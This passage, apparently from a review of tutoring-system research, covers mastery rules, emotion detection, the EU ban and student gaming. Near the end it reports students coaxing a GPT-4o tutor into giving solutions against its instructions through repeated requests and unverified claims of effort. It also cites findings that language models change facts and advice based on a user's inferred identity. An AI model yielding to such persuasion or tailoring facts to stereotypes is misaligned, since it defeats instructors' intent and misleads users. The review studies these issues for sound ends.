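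This is decent evidence that some of the practice was unnecessary, but it is weaker than it sounds. Fourteen of the 22 minutes came from the first unit, where the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't establish that they learned equally well. The experiment also hardly tested the remedy for too little practice, because students spent only 0.3 minutes longer on the unit where the researchers lowered the assumed initial knowledge.

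Some psychologists would object to calling the extra practice unnecessary. AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column published by an American teachers' union, argues that knowledge becomes long-lasting only if students keep practicing after they master it. The geometry researchers partly agreed. They thought more practice would help students remember if the tutor spread it out, but the rectangle problems all came within a short period. A tutor that uses the standard Bayesian model can't plan such spacing, because the model doesn't account for forgetting.

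### Learners who never reach the threshold

Under the mastery rule, a student who fails a problem gets another one. This works if the student is making progress. But the student from the last section, who could add fractions only when the denominators were equal, would never reach the threshold if problems with equal and unequal denominators alternated.

Joseph Beck and Yue Gong (2013) called this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in mud or snow. They counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten problems without mastery. Mastery in this research usually means three right answers in a row. Wan and Beck's *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning* reports that this count came to 31 per cent of student-skill pairs in the algebra Cognitive Tutor and 38 per cent in ASSISTments.

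These figures may overstate the problem. In their own study of ASSISTments, which covered almost a full year, Wan and Beck found a rate of only about 20 per cent, and that included students who stopped before the tenth problem without mastering the skill. A student who gives up after four problems might have mastered it with more practice. Still, even half that rate would mean many students doing problems that don't help them.

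Many students who wheel-spin probably lack a skill that the tutor isn't teaching at that moment. A student who doesn't understand that 1/2 equals 2/4 will struggle to add 1/3 and 1/4, however many such sums the tutor sets. Wan and Beck scored students' performance on prerequisite skills and found that those in the lowest of five bands wheel-spun 50 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the highest band. However, performance on two randomly chosen other skills predicted wheel-spinning about as well. The prerequisite score may therefore partly reflect general ability, diligence or help at home, in which case reviewing the prerequisites would help less than the gap between the bands suggests.

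Motivation seems to be a smaller part of the problem. In *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, Rodrigo and Beck (2014) analysed observations of Filipino students and concluded that confusion causes wheel-spinning, that boredom has no causal connection with it, and that wheel-spinning leads students to game the system rather than the other way round. These causal claims come from statistical analysis of observed behaviour, so they are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that students start to exploit the hints when honest work fails. Students who wheel-spin may also repeat the same mistake until it becomes a habit, according to *Persistence Is Not Always Productive* (2019), an article on the news site EdSurge.

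Tutoring systems need a way to move on students who do not master a section. The Cognitive Tutor does this when it runs out of problems for the section, and teachers can also move students by hand. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) reports how often this happened in 18 high schools during a large randomised trial of the algebra program. In the first year, 85 per cent of the sections that students worked on ended in mastery and 13 per cent ended because the problems ran out. In the second year, the figures were 81 and 15 per cent. Teachers moved students out of 1 or 2 per cent of sections overall, but out of 14 per cent in Texas in the second year.

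Moving students on before mastery appears to have lowered their scores on the final test. Teachers didn't choose these students at random, and the effect varied widely between classrooms, but lower scores are what one would expect if the threshold helps students learn. Other results from the trial fit that explanation less well. The tutor raised high-school scores only in the second year, when students left more sections unmastered and more often worked through the units out of order. An earlier analysis by Sales and Pane had also suggested that the students most likely to master their sections may have gained less from the tutor than others. The second-year gain may have come from teachers getting better at using the program. But the trial gives no clear evidence that the tutor's benefits came from holding students to the threshold.

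### Fast and slow learners

One set of parameters per skill has to serve everyone who uses the tutor. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated what happens when some learners are faster than others. Their slow learners had a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a skill at each attempt, and their fast learners had a 30 per cent chance. Nobody knew the skill at the start, and everyone had a guess rate and a slip rate of 0.2. The researchers fitted one Bayesian model to a mixture of the two groups, which produced a learning rate of about 10 per cent. They then compared several rules for stopping, with 5,000 simulated learners of each kind:

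| Stopping rule | Slow learners passed without the skill | Fast learners passed without the skill | Needless problems, slow | Needless problems, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model, shared parameters | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Bayesian model, separate parameters | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |
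| Additive factors model | 0.2% | 0.02% | 19.4 | 9.7 |

Needless problems are those that learners did after they had already acquired the skill, averaged over the learners who acquired it.

When the tutor used the same parameters for everyone, about 95 per cent of slow learners had learned a skill by the time the tutor moved them on, which is what a 0.95 threshold is meant to ensure. The figure for fast learners was about five points higher. Doroudi and Brunskill worry that even gaps of this size could build up where each topic depends on earlier ones. If the chances were independent across 20 skills, about two-thirds of slow learners would finish with at least one skill that the tutor wrongly judged they had learned, compared with 6 per cent of fast learners. Adapting to the learner was still far better than giving everyone the same number of problems, which would require about 46 needless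 problems per student on average to get the difference between the groups this low.

Requiring three right answers in a row, as ASSISTments has done, was the least fair of these rules. It has no parameters to get wrong, but it treats a streak as equally good evidence for everyone. Requiring a longer streak helped in the simulation, but it may help less with real students. Doroudi and Brunskill report that when Khan Academy required ten right answers in a row, students who had needed more problems to reach ten were more likely to get the next one wrong.

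Giving slow and fast learners separate parameters nearly closed the gap, but only because the model correctly described how the simulated learners learned. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated learners who improve gradually, as the additive factors model assumes, and used the two-state Bayesian model to decide when they had mastered the skill. At that point, slow learners had a 49 per cent chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60 per cent chance. With separate parameters, the figures were 45 and 56 per cent, so the gap remained 11 percentage points.

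The low success rates are more worrying than the gap. The Bayesian model has only two states, so it needed a slip rate of about 0.4 to fit gradual improvement, which means that a learner who "knows" the skill still gets four questions in ten wrong. The tutor could therefore calculate a 95 per cent probability of mastery for someone who was getting half the questions wrong.

When the additive factors model made the decisions instead, both groups reached about 96 per cent, which is unsurprising because the learners had been built to follow that model. It also did well on the two-state learners, as the table shows, but it gave slow learners 19 needless problems each.

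Later research has questioned whether people differ so much in how fast they learn. In 2023 Koedinger and colleagues analysed 27 sets of logs from tutors, online courses and educational games, and found that students differed far more in what they knew at the start than in how fast they learned. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures: a student at the 25th percentile for initial knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80 per cent accuracy, while one at the 75th needed about 4. Students at the same percentiles for learning rate needed 8 and 7.

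In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern among more than 15,000 users of MATHia, the current version of the Cognitive Tutor. Their employer sells MATHia. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* also reports the pattern in university general chemistry. Simpson and colleagues conclude that students who start behind can learn at the same rate as others but need more opportunities to catch up. If so, a fair tutor mainly needs to estimate each student's starting point separately, and using one learning rate for everyone would do little harm.

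But the mastery rule may have distorted this finding. A tutor stops setting problems once a student reaches the threshold, so faster learners leave shorter records. Learning usually levels off with practice, but the statistical model fits a straight line to each record, so the slope depends partly on the record's length. When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the spread in starting levels barely changed.

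In one set of high-school geometry logs, the model was fitted separately to records of up to ten attempts and to longer ones. In the short records, a student one standard deviation above the average learned about three times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. In the long records, the ratio was only about 1.4. The threefold difference is smaller than the sixfold one that Doroudi and Brunskill simulated, but it is probably large enough that using the same parameters for every student would serve some worse than others.

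## Inferring feelings and personal traits

Two students can give the same wrong answers when one is puzzled and the other has stopped trying. Knowledge tracing treats them alike, although they probably need different help. Some tutoring systems therefore add detectors, which are programs that label a student's state or behaviour from logs or sensors.

### Building a boredom detector

A detector learns from examples that people have labelled. In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues built detectors for Crystal Island, a game in which students investigate a disease outbreak at a research station. Their data came from 124 students at an American middle school.

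The labels came from two sources. Trained observers watched one student at a time, for up to 20 seconds, and recorded the first state they saw: boredom, concentration, confusion, delight or frustration. This produced 1,716 labels. Meanwhile, a character in the game sent students text messages asking how they felt, which produced another 547.

The features were measurements, taken from the game's log, of what the student was doing at the time, such as how long the last action took, how many articles the student had read more than once, and how much of the last minute they had spent testing hypotheses. A standard learning algorithm then searched for combinations of features that were associated with each label. In the simplest case, it gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the student is bored.

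The researchers split the students into four groups, trained the detector on three and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until each group had been the test group. A detector tested on the same students it was trained on might do well just by learning their individual habits.

Other detectors use cameras, microphones or pressure-sensitive chairs. Confused learners, for example, tend to lower their brows and tighten their eyelids, according to *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014), a review of research on that emotion.

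### What the accuracy means for one person

The Crystal Island detector trained on observers' labels reached an AUC of 0.80 for boredom, which means it rates a moment when a student is bored above one when a student isn't four times out of five. However, the observers recorded boredom only 4.7 per cent of the time, and detectors of rare states raise many false alarms.

If students were bored in 47 of 1,000 moments, a detector with an AUC of 0.80 could typically catch 33 of the 47 if we accepted false alarms in a quarter of the other moments. With 238 false alarms, only one alarm in eight would be right. A stricter setting, with false alarms in 5 per cent of the other moments, would catch about 15 of the 47, and three alarms in four would still be wrong. These numbers are illustrative, but the stricter setting roughly matches the detector's reported kappa of 0.20. Kappa measures agreement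 beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Cameras aren't necessarily more accurate. In a school computer lab where up to 30 students played a physics game, a system that inferred students' feelings from their faces and body movements had an AUC of 0.61 for boredom, 0.65 for confusion and 0.87 for delight, which is presumably easier to see.

Errors like these matter less to a researcher studying which lessons bore students, because many of them cancel out in an average over thousands of moments. A tutor can't average out errors this way when it interrupts one student. *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning* describes log-based detectors as usable in aggregate for scientific discovery but often not good enough for intervening in real lessons.

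### Two kinds of boredom

Better algorithms would not settle what the label should be. The observers and the students in the Crystal Island study gave very different pictures of the same lessons:

| State | Share of observers' labels | Share of students' own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 82.2% | 28.9% |
| Boredom | 4.7% | 31.7% |
| Confusion | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Delight or happiness | 1.3% | 16.8% |
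| Frustration | 5.1% | 7.6% |

Some of the difference may come from timing, since students mostly saw the game's question when they reached certain milestones. But the detectors trained on the two kinds of label also produced different ratings for the same 20-second clips. The two boredom detectors' ratings correlated at only 0.09. The detector of self-reported boredom correlated more strongly with the detector of observed confusion, at 0.17.

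Although the two sets of labels disagree, both seem to contain real information. Students that either boredom detector rated as more bored reported less interest in the activity. Observed boredom also correlated with smaller learning gains (−0.39, though only 46 students had the data), while self-reported boredom correlated with lower confidence in one's own ability. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that a student may feel bored by the material and still work at it attentively. Whether a tutor is right to say "you seem bored" therefore depends on whether observers or students supplied the labels.

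### Boredom, frustration and confusion

Even so, researchers have used the labels to learn which unpleasant feelings should worry a tutor. In *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored*, Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2010) compared three programs. American college students used AutoTutor, which teaches through typed conversation, and Filipino high-school students used a puzzle game and an algebra tutor. The college students judged their own feelings from video recordings, while trained observers judged the high-school students' feelings. Two observers watching the same student agreed with a kappa of 0.63, which is well short of perfect agreement.

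The researchers wanted to know which feelings last. A common state will often follow itself by chance, so they corrected for how common each one was:

L = (chance of the state given that it was just present − its overall chance) / (1 − its overall chance).

L is 0 if students in a state are no more likely than usual to be in it at the next observation, and 1 if the state always continues. For boredom, L was 0.13 in AutoTutor, 0.26 in the puzzle game and 0.21 in the algebra tutor. If students are bored 5 per cent of the time overall, an L of 0.21 means that a bored student has a 25 per cent chance of being bored at the next observation, three minutes later in the algebra tutor. Frustration was less persistent, with L at 0.06, 0.12 and 0.07 in the same order.

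In the algebra tutor, bored students were also more likely to game the system at the next observation, while none of the frustrated students did so. Baker and colleagues concluded that designers should worry more about boredom than frustration, which had received most of the attention. The evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. The link between boredom and gaming did not appear in the puzzle game overall, where only eight students were ever bored, and boredom's persistence there was only marginally significant. Still, *From Reaction to Anticipation* describes a study of ASSISTments in which detected boredom was associated with lower state test scores and frustration, surprisingly, with higher ones.

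Boredom is harmful, but a tutor that gave every bored student a harder problem would often make things worse. *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System* found that boredom was more common on material that students knew poorly. It also found that frustration was common on both very easy and very difficult material.

Confusion can be part of learning. In *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*, D'Mello and Graesser propose that engaged learners become confused when they meet a contradiction or an obstacle. In their model, learners who resolve the confusion by thinking become engaged again, while the rest become frustrated and eventually bored.

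They and their colleagues tested part of this idea by confusing people on purpose. Learners discussed flawed scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, who sometimes contradicted each other. The learner had to say who was right, and the program later corrected anything misleading. Contradictions did not improve learning among people who weren't confused by them, but those who were confused learned substantially more than they did from discussions without contradictions. They also did better at finding flaws in unfamiliar studies.

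This is suggestive, but the experimenters controlled only the contradictions, not whether learners became confused. People who noticed a contradiction may simply have been paying more attention. D'Mello and Graesser think the benefit comes from the effort to resolve the confusion. In another of their experiments, people tried to work out why devices such as doorbells had broken down. Those who partly resolved their confusion did better on a later test than those who stayed confused.

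If that is right, a tutor that tries to remove every unpleasant feeling may also remove useful work. The quickest way to end a student's confusion is usually to give the answer. The detector then stops registering confusion, but the student has lost the chance to work out what was wrong. Leaving everyone confused would be no better, and D'Mello and Graesser advise against deliberately confusing students who are struggling, unmotivated or likely to drop out. A tutor would need to track how long the confusion has lasted and whether the student is making progress, which is much harder than detecting a frown. When D'Mello and Graesser wrote their review, nobody had measured how much confusion is too much, and they expected the answer to vary with the person and the task.

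### A tutor that responds to feelings

Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and their colleagues built a version of AutoTutor that detected boredom, confusion and frustration from the conversation and the student's posture and face. It chose among these three feelings and a neutral state, and was right about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for random guessing.

When the tutor detected one of these feelings, it said something encouraging, with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. It attributed the difficulty to the material rather than the student. To a confused student it might say, "Some of this material can be confusing. Just keep going." Its hints and explanations followed the same rules as the ordinary version's.

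*I Feel Your Pain*, a review of such systems by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 84 learners had two half-hour sessions with either the emotional version of a tutor or the ordinary one. Among learners who started with little knowledge, those using the emotional version learned more in the second session, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but not in the first. Learners who started with more knowledge did not benefit from the emotional version in either session, and in the first they learned less with it than similar learners did with the ordinary tutor. Perhaps sympathy helps only learners who have had time to run into trouble, and irritates those who are doing fine.

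The experiment doesn't show that the benefit came from detecting emotions. Nobody tested a tutor that made the same encouraging remarks at random moments, which might have done as well. An experiment with a spoken physics tutor did include this kind of comparison. The tutor gave one group extra explanation when a student's answer was correct but sounded uncertain, gave a second group extra explanation at random, and gave a third group none. Among the 72 students, those whose tutor responded to uncertainty learned slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

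Weaker students may not generally gain the most from this kind of tutoring. Another tutor tracked students' eyes and, when they looked away, told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. In an experiment with 48 learners, students with high scholastic aptitude gained the most, while those with low aptitude learned somewhat less with the reminders than without them. D'Mello and colleagues found that the effects of emotion-responsive teaching almost always depended on the learner or the situation. Some of these differences are probably real, but studies this small can easily produce differences between subgroups by chance.

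### What a chatbot infers about its user

Chatbots usually work from text alone, and people seldom tell a computer tutor how they feel. In 1,167 student responses to AutoTutor, D'Mello and Graesser found just one "I'm confused". The wording still contained clues, since confused students used fewer connecting words such as "because".

Text also contains clues to a person's age, education and social class. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tested whether a chatbot picks these up. They had language models write conversations in the voices of different kinds of users, and fed these to a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal numbers as input, to identify each user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were highly accurate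 on these artificial users, who were probably more stereotyped than real people.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers. For example, they shifted the numbers to represent a less educated user and asked the same question again, and the answer changed to suit that kind of user. Although nobody had designed them, Llama 2 had acquired something like a learner model and a teaching policy during training.

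Later work suggests these inferences can be hard to correct. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) gave models conversations with stereotyped clues, such as interests people associate with a particular group. For some groups, the models' internal representation of the user still matched the stereotype even after the user explicitly stated a different identity.

Adjusting an answer to its reader is often right, since a ten-year-old and a doctor who ask about vaccines need different explanations. Changing the substance of the answer is worse. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that clues to a user's identity affected models' medical advice, salary recommendations and even answers to factual questions about politics.

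Experiments from 2026 suggest that models can respond strongly to information about a user that they are poor at estimating. Khanmigo gave away far fewer answers once it received a label for the student's level, but the models that Watanabe and Ishimaru tested were poor at estimating people's expertise from their work messages. A tutor that acted on its own poor estimate of a student's level could confidently give the wrong kind of help, and the student would have little reason to suspect it.

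### The EU's ban on inferring emotions in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The article makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so improving teaching does not qualify. Separately, the Act exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

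The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the limited reliability of emotion recognition and partly by the imbalance of power in schools and workplaces. The first reason fits the evidence from tutoring systems well. The second would still apply if the detectors became accurate, because a student can't easily refuse a system that the school requires.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, doesn't repeat this condition, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply it there too. On that reading, which is not binding on the courts, the ban covers inferring emotions from faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm but not from the content of what someone writes. For ordinary teaching, a European school could not use the version of AutoTutor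 that tracked students' faces and posture, but it could use a chatbot that inferred boredom from their words. The ban also would not stop that chatbot from guessing students' education or social class, because these are not emotions.

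## How learners game the tutor

The methods described so far work only if students are trying to do the tasks, and some students would rather just get through them. *Gaming the System* traces the first report of this behavior to 1973, when students did computer exercises on teletype machines. Some researchers called it "sleazing", a word coined by a high-school student, until Ryan Baker held a contest for a better term, which "gaming the system" won.

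### Two ways to get the answer

Learners game the tutor in two ways. They click through the hints without reading them and copy the answer from the last one, or they guess systematically, for example by typing 1, 2, 3 and 4 until one turns green, or by clicking every box in a multiple-choice list.

Gaming differs from cheating because the student breaks no rule. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) compares it to courses that teach American students to guess better on the SAT, a college entrance exam, by exploiting how its questions are built. Most people accept that on an exam, where the goal is a high score, but in a tutor a right answer matters only as a sign that the student is learning.

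### Gaming in five classrooms

The same study measured how gaming relates to learning. Seventy students aged about 12 to 14, at two suburban schools in the northeastern United States, used a Cognitive Tutor for two class periods to learn to draw scatterplots. They took a test just before using the tutor and another just after. Two observers watched students one at a time, for 20 seconds each, in an order fixed before the lesson. They watched from the corner of the eye so that students wouldn't notice. They made 563 observations, about eight per student.

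Students were on task 82 per cent of the time. The rest of the time went as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of time | Share of students who did it at least once | Correlation with post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about other things | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary activity, such as surfing the web | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

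Of these four behaviours, only gaming had a statistically significant correlation with post-test scores. That correlation was about as strong as the one between pre-test and post-test scores (0.32), and it was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for pre-test scores and general academic achievement.

Lost time can't explain this, because students spent nearly four times as long chatting as gaming. One possible reason is that students still have to return to the same step after chatting, whereas gaming gets them past it.

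Eight students gamed the tutor more than 10 per cent of the time. They averaged 44 per cent on the post-test, compared with 78 per cent for the 53 students who were never seen gaming. But the heavy gamers had started out knowing far less, averaging 8 per cent on the pre-test against 49 per cent for the non-gamers. A fairer comparison is with the 24 non-gamers who also scored 17 per cent or less on the pre-test. This group averaged 7 per cent on the pre-test and 68 per cent on the post-test. The 24-point gap in post-test scores is large, but with just eight heavy gamers it was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

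The label "heavy gamer" is also based on very few observations. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, and the observers saw 17 students gaming, so they probably caught most of these students only once. A student caught once in eight observations has a gaming rate of 12.5 per cent, which is above the 10 per cent cutoff, but a student caught once in ten is not above it. The cutoff may not matter much, though, because the lighter gamers also did worse than the non-gamers who started low. The class averages imply that these nine students started at about 15 per cent and finished at about 54.

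The study is correlational, and another of its results suggests that gaming may not fully account for the low scores. Students who talked more with the teacher or classmates about the material also scored lower on the post-test (−0.24), even after the same controls. This is probably because struggling students asked for more help and the controls did not fully remove this difference, not because talking about mathematics harmed learning. Students who talked more also tended to game more (0.37), so part of the link between gaming and low scores may likewise reflect students who were already struggling. Baker and colleagues suggest instead that these students used the people around them as another source of answers.

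Later studies have mostly found the same negative relationship. *LLM-Based Approaches for Detecting Gaming the System* (2025) reports that gaming was associated with less learning even in open-ended answers, which students had to write in their own words within a mathematics game.

Estimates of how many students game the tutor vary widely. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* puts the share at 10 to 40 per cent across the systems studied. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vanacore and colleagues (2024) found 94 per cent. Differences in definition and length of observation probably account for some of the gap. An observer who watches a student for under three minutes in total will miss most of what a year of logs contains.

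### Skipping what one already knows

Some gaming probably does no harm. In the geometry tutor described earlier, students kept practising the area of a rectangle although most could find it from the start. If one of those students clicks through the hints on the ninth rectangle, they save a minute and miss no practice they need. But a student who can't yet find the area of a trapezoid does need the practice, and misses it by clicking through the hints.

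The heavy gamers in the 2004 study were almost certainly doing the harmful kind of gaming, because none of them scored above 17 per cent on the pre-test, so they knew little of the material well enough to skip it. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game on the steps they find hardest. That would explain how gaming could take up so little time and still be associated with such low scores.

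Harmful and non-harmful gaming can look identical in a log, with several hint requests in a few seconds followed by the right answer. A total that counts both will probably understate how closely harmful gaming is related to poor learning.

### Motives and lesson design

In 2004 Baker and colleagues proposed two explanations for why students game the tutor. Some students may care more about finishing than about understanding. Others may have decided after early failures that they have no aptitude, and so avoid anything difficult. The researchers were fairly confident that lack of interest was not the reason, because students who gamed heavily spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour as those who didn't game (15 and 14 per cent).

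This confidence seems premature. In the 2010 study of three programs described earlier, bored students in the algebra tutor were more likely to game at the next observation. A bored student might well game instead of chatting, so the two behaviours need not rise together. The failure explanation has more support, since Rodrigo and Beck also concluded that students start to game after they get stuck. Questionnaires about goals and attitudes have predicted gaming only weakly.

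Gaming also depends on the setting. Baker recalls a colleague who saw no reason to study gaming, because students in her laboratory stopped when she told them to. In classrooms, he writes, students typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away.

Whether students game the tutor depends partly on the lesson. In one middle-school tutor, differences between lessons explained 55 per cent of the variation in gaming, and differences between students explained only 16 per cent. In the algebra Cognitive Tutor, each explained 18 per cent. These figures come from *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, a project by Baker, Corbett and colleagues to find out why some lessons made students game.

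The researchers described about twenty algebra lessons using 79 features and used a detector to label 1.2 million student actions. Students gamed more in lessons where the toolbar icons were unclear, where the same number stood for two different things, or where the hints referred to abstract principles. They gamed less in lessons on solving equations and in those where the problems included some text that wasn't strictly mathematical. The final model explained 56 per cent of the variance in gaming with three predictors: a cluster of eight related features, whether the starting point was unclear, and whether the lesson was about solving equations.

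*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure of 56 per cent as more than five times what student traits such as interest in mathematics explain. The comparison is misleading because the analysis of lesson features had one data point per lesson, so the 56 per cent is a share of the differences between lessons. Lessons accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in gaming in that tutor, so the features explain roughly 10 per cent of the total. Choosing the best predictors from 79 features with only about twenty lessons also makes the fit look better than it is.

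Design probably matters, especially given the middle-school result. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* mentions another study in which gaming depended more on the learning environment than on the student population. But the evidence doesn't show that a clearer toolbar would stop most students from gaming, and lessons with confusing toolbars may have been worse in other ways. An experiment that redesigned the lessons would be a much better test.

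### What students say while gaming

Zhang and colleagues found that students were often thinking hard while gaming a tutor, even though gaming looks like mindless clicking. They had ten university students talk aloud while solving problems in a chemistry tutor, and prompted anyone who stayed silent for more than five seconds. They cut the tutor's log into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that students were gaming in 39 of them.

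Students spoke more while gaming, averaging 105 words per clip compared with 74 otherwise. They read out or restated information from the tutor in 46 per cent of gaming clips and 24 per cent of the others. They were also more likely to read something on the screen and act on it at once, whereas students who weren't gaming more often stated a plan and then carried it out. One student who was gaming read out a hint about a molecular weight of 32.04 grams, said "Let's see what that means", and typed 3204.

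Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaming may be a poor form of self-regulation, in which students react to the tutor instead of planning. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers used frequent hint requests as one sign of gaming and counted reading a hint aloud as processing information, so some link between gaming and processing information was almost guaranteed. Reading hints aloud would also make students say more words.

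The evidence that students plan less while gaming is even weaker. They stated a plan in about 8 of the 39 gaming clips and 21 of the 78 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.54 to 0.55, which is far too narrow for so few clips. Talking to a researcher may also change how people game, and bored 13-year-olds clicking through hints in class might have less to say.

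### What gaming does to the learner model

The damage from gaming depends on how the tutor scores hints. The Cognitive Tutors in the 2004 study credited a student with knowing a skill when the student got the step right on the first try, so a student who went straight to the hints couldn't earn that credit.

The learner in the section on knowledge tracing starts with an estimated 0.30 probability of knowing the skill. If the tutor counts a hint request as a wrong answer, the estimate falls to 0.15. That is reasonable if the student lacks the skill, but too low if the student knows it and clicked to save time. In that case, the tutor sets more problems on the same skill, which the student presumably wanted to avoid. If a tutor instead counted an answer copied from the last hint as right, the estimate would rise to 0.69. After three copied answers it would reach 0.98, and the tutor would move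 on.

Scoring only the first try prevents this, but a patient student can still advance by waiting for problems to repeat. Baker and colleagues note that the tutor eventually ran out of problems and reassigned old ones, so a student who remembered the answers could get them right on the first try. Teachers also reported moving students on so that they would not fall too far behind.

Systematic guessing causes less trouble under first-try scoring, because only the first guess counts. On a step with five options, a student without the skill guesses right one time in five, which a guess rate of 0.2 allows for. The skill estimate goes wrong mainly when the developers have set the guess rate too low, as in the true-or-false example. It can also underestimate a student who knows the skill but always starts with the first option out of laziness.

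Both forms of gaming also violate the assumption that every attempt is practice. The Bayesian and additive factors models give a student who copies ten answers the same credit for practice as one who works them out. But Liu and colleagues cite research by Gong and others in which students who gamed hardly improved.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure by simulation how much gaming damages the models' predictions. They used logs from 1,709 ASSISTments students and 59 students using the algebra Cognitive Tutor, and added artificial gaming to 5, 25 or 50 per cent of the training data. They trained the Bayesian model, the additive factors model and deep knowledge tracing on the altered data, then measured the percentage change in AUC on data they hadn't altered.

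To simulate careless guessing, the researchers randomly changed right answers to wrong ones. These random errors lowered the AUC most, by 15.2 per cent on average. The largest drop was 28 per cent, for the additive factors model on the algebra data when half the training data was affected. A model that started with an AUC of 0.70 would then do no better than chance. Deep knowledge tracing lost up to 24 per cent on the ASSISTments data.

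The researchers tested hint abuse only on the ASSISTments data, by inserting bursts of three to five hint requests, half of them followed by a right answer. This lowered the AUC by just 1.8 per cent on average. The results also depended on how they divided the data. When they tested the models on students who were not in the training data, no model changed by more than about 2.3 per cent, and the additive factors model improved slightly. When they held out a different fifth of the students for each skill, the additive factors model lost between 7 and 9 per cent.

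Systematic guessing, simulated as a run of wrong answers followed by a right one, made almost no difference on average. The largest reported loss was 5 per cent, again for the additive factors model.

Hint abuse and systematic guessing may do more harm than the AUC suggests. The random errors are the least realistic of the three simulated behaviors, since a student who guesses without the skill is sometimes right, but the simulation never turns a wrong answer into a right one. More importantly, the AUC measures how well a model predicts answers, and Beck and Chang showed with the Reading Tutor that two fits can predict equally well yet give very different estimates of what children know. Liu and colleagues point out that the Bayesian model can absorb gaming into its guess and slip rates, which keeps the predictions good while the parameters lose their meaning. They left for future work the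 effect on estimates of mastery, which determine what the tutor does next.

Gaming can also hurt honest students, because developers fit the tutor's parameters to everyone's logs. If many earlier students copied answers and learned nothing, the fitted learning rate will be too low, and the tutor will give later students more practice than they need.

### Getting answers out of a language model

A language model tutor has no fixed last hint, but students can keep asking it for the answer. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger et al., 2026) analysed 142,526 messages that 309 students sent to a tutor in a cybersecurity course at Arizona State University. The tutor used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had instructions to guide students with questions, and had no access to the solutions. One student asked for step-by-step commands six times, with small variations, until the tutor had given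 enough away. Another, when the tutor asked for evidence of effort, replied "yes i tried" and then begged for the correct commands. Unlike a Cognitive Tutor, a language model can be persuaded, and it may accept a claim of effort that it has no way to check.

Copied answers could also distort a learner model built from conversation. If a program marks each of the student's turns as right or wrong, as in the dialogue studies described earlier, a student who repeats what the tutor just said may get credit for knowing it.

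Students asked for a full solution in only 3.5 per cent of messages in the cybersecurity course, but this figure leaves out subtler ways of getting the tutor to do the work. In some long conversations, students pasted in their code, tried the suggested change, reported that it hadn't worked and pasted again. This resembles systematic guessing, with the tutor supplying the guesses. Students asked for the solution at least once in about 26 per cent of the long conversations that the researchers classed as reactive, compared with 12 per cent of those where the student led. The participants had agreed to let researchers analyse their conversations, which may have discouraged the most blatant requests.

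Kobler and colleagues found far more answer-seeking in 500 conversations from university courses. They used GPT-5 to classify the conversations and counted 66.5 per cent as answer-seeking on four tools designed to guide students, and 92 per cent on an unrestricted assistant. These figures are for whole conversations rather than messages, and they are based on a much broader definition of answer-seeking, which is not the same as gaming. One of the four tools was meant for practice with past exam questions, and it scored lowest for learning orientation even though, as the researchers acknowledge, students were using it as intended.

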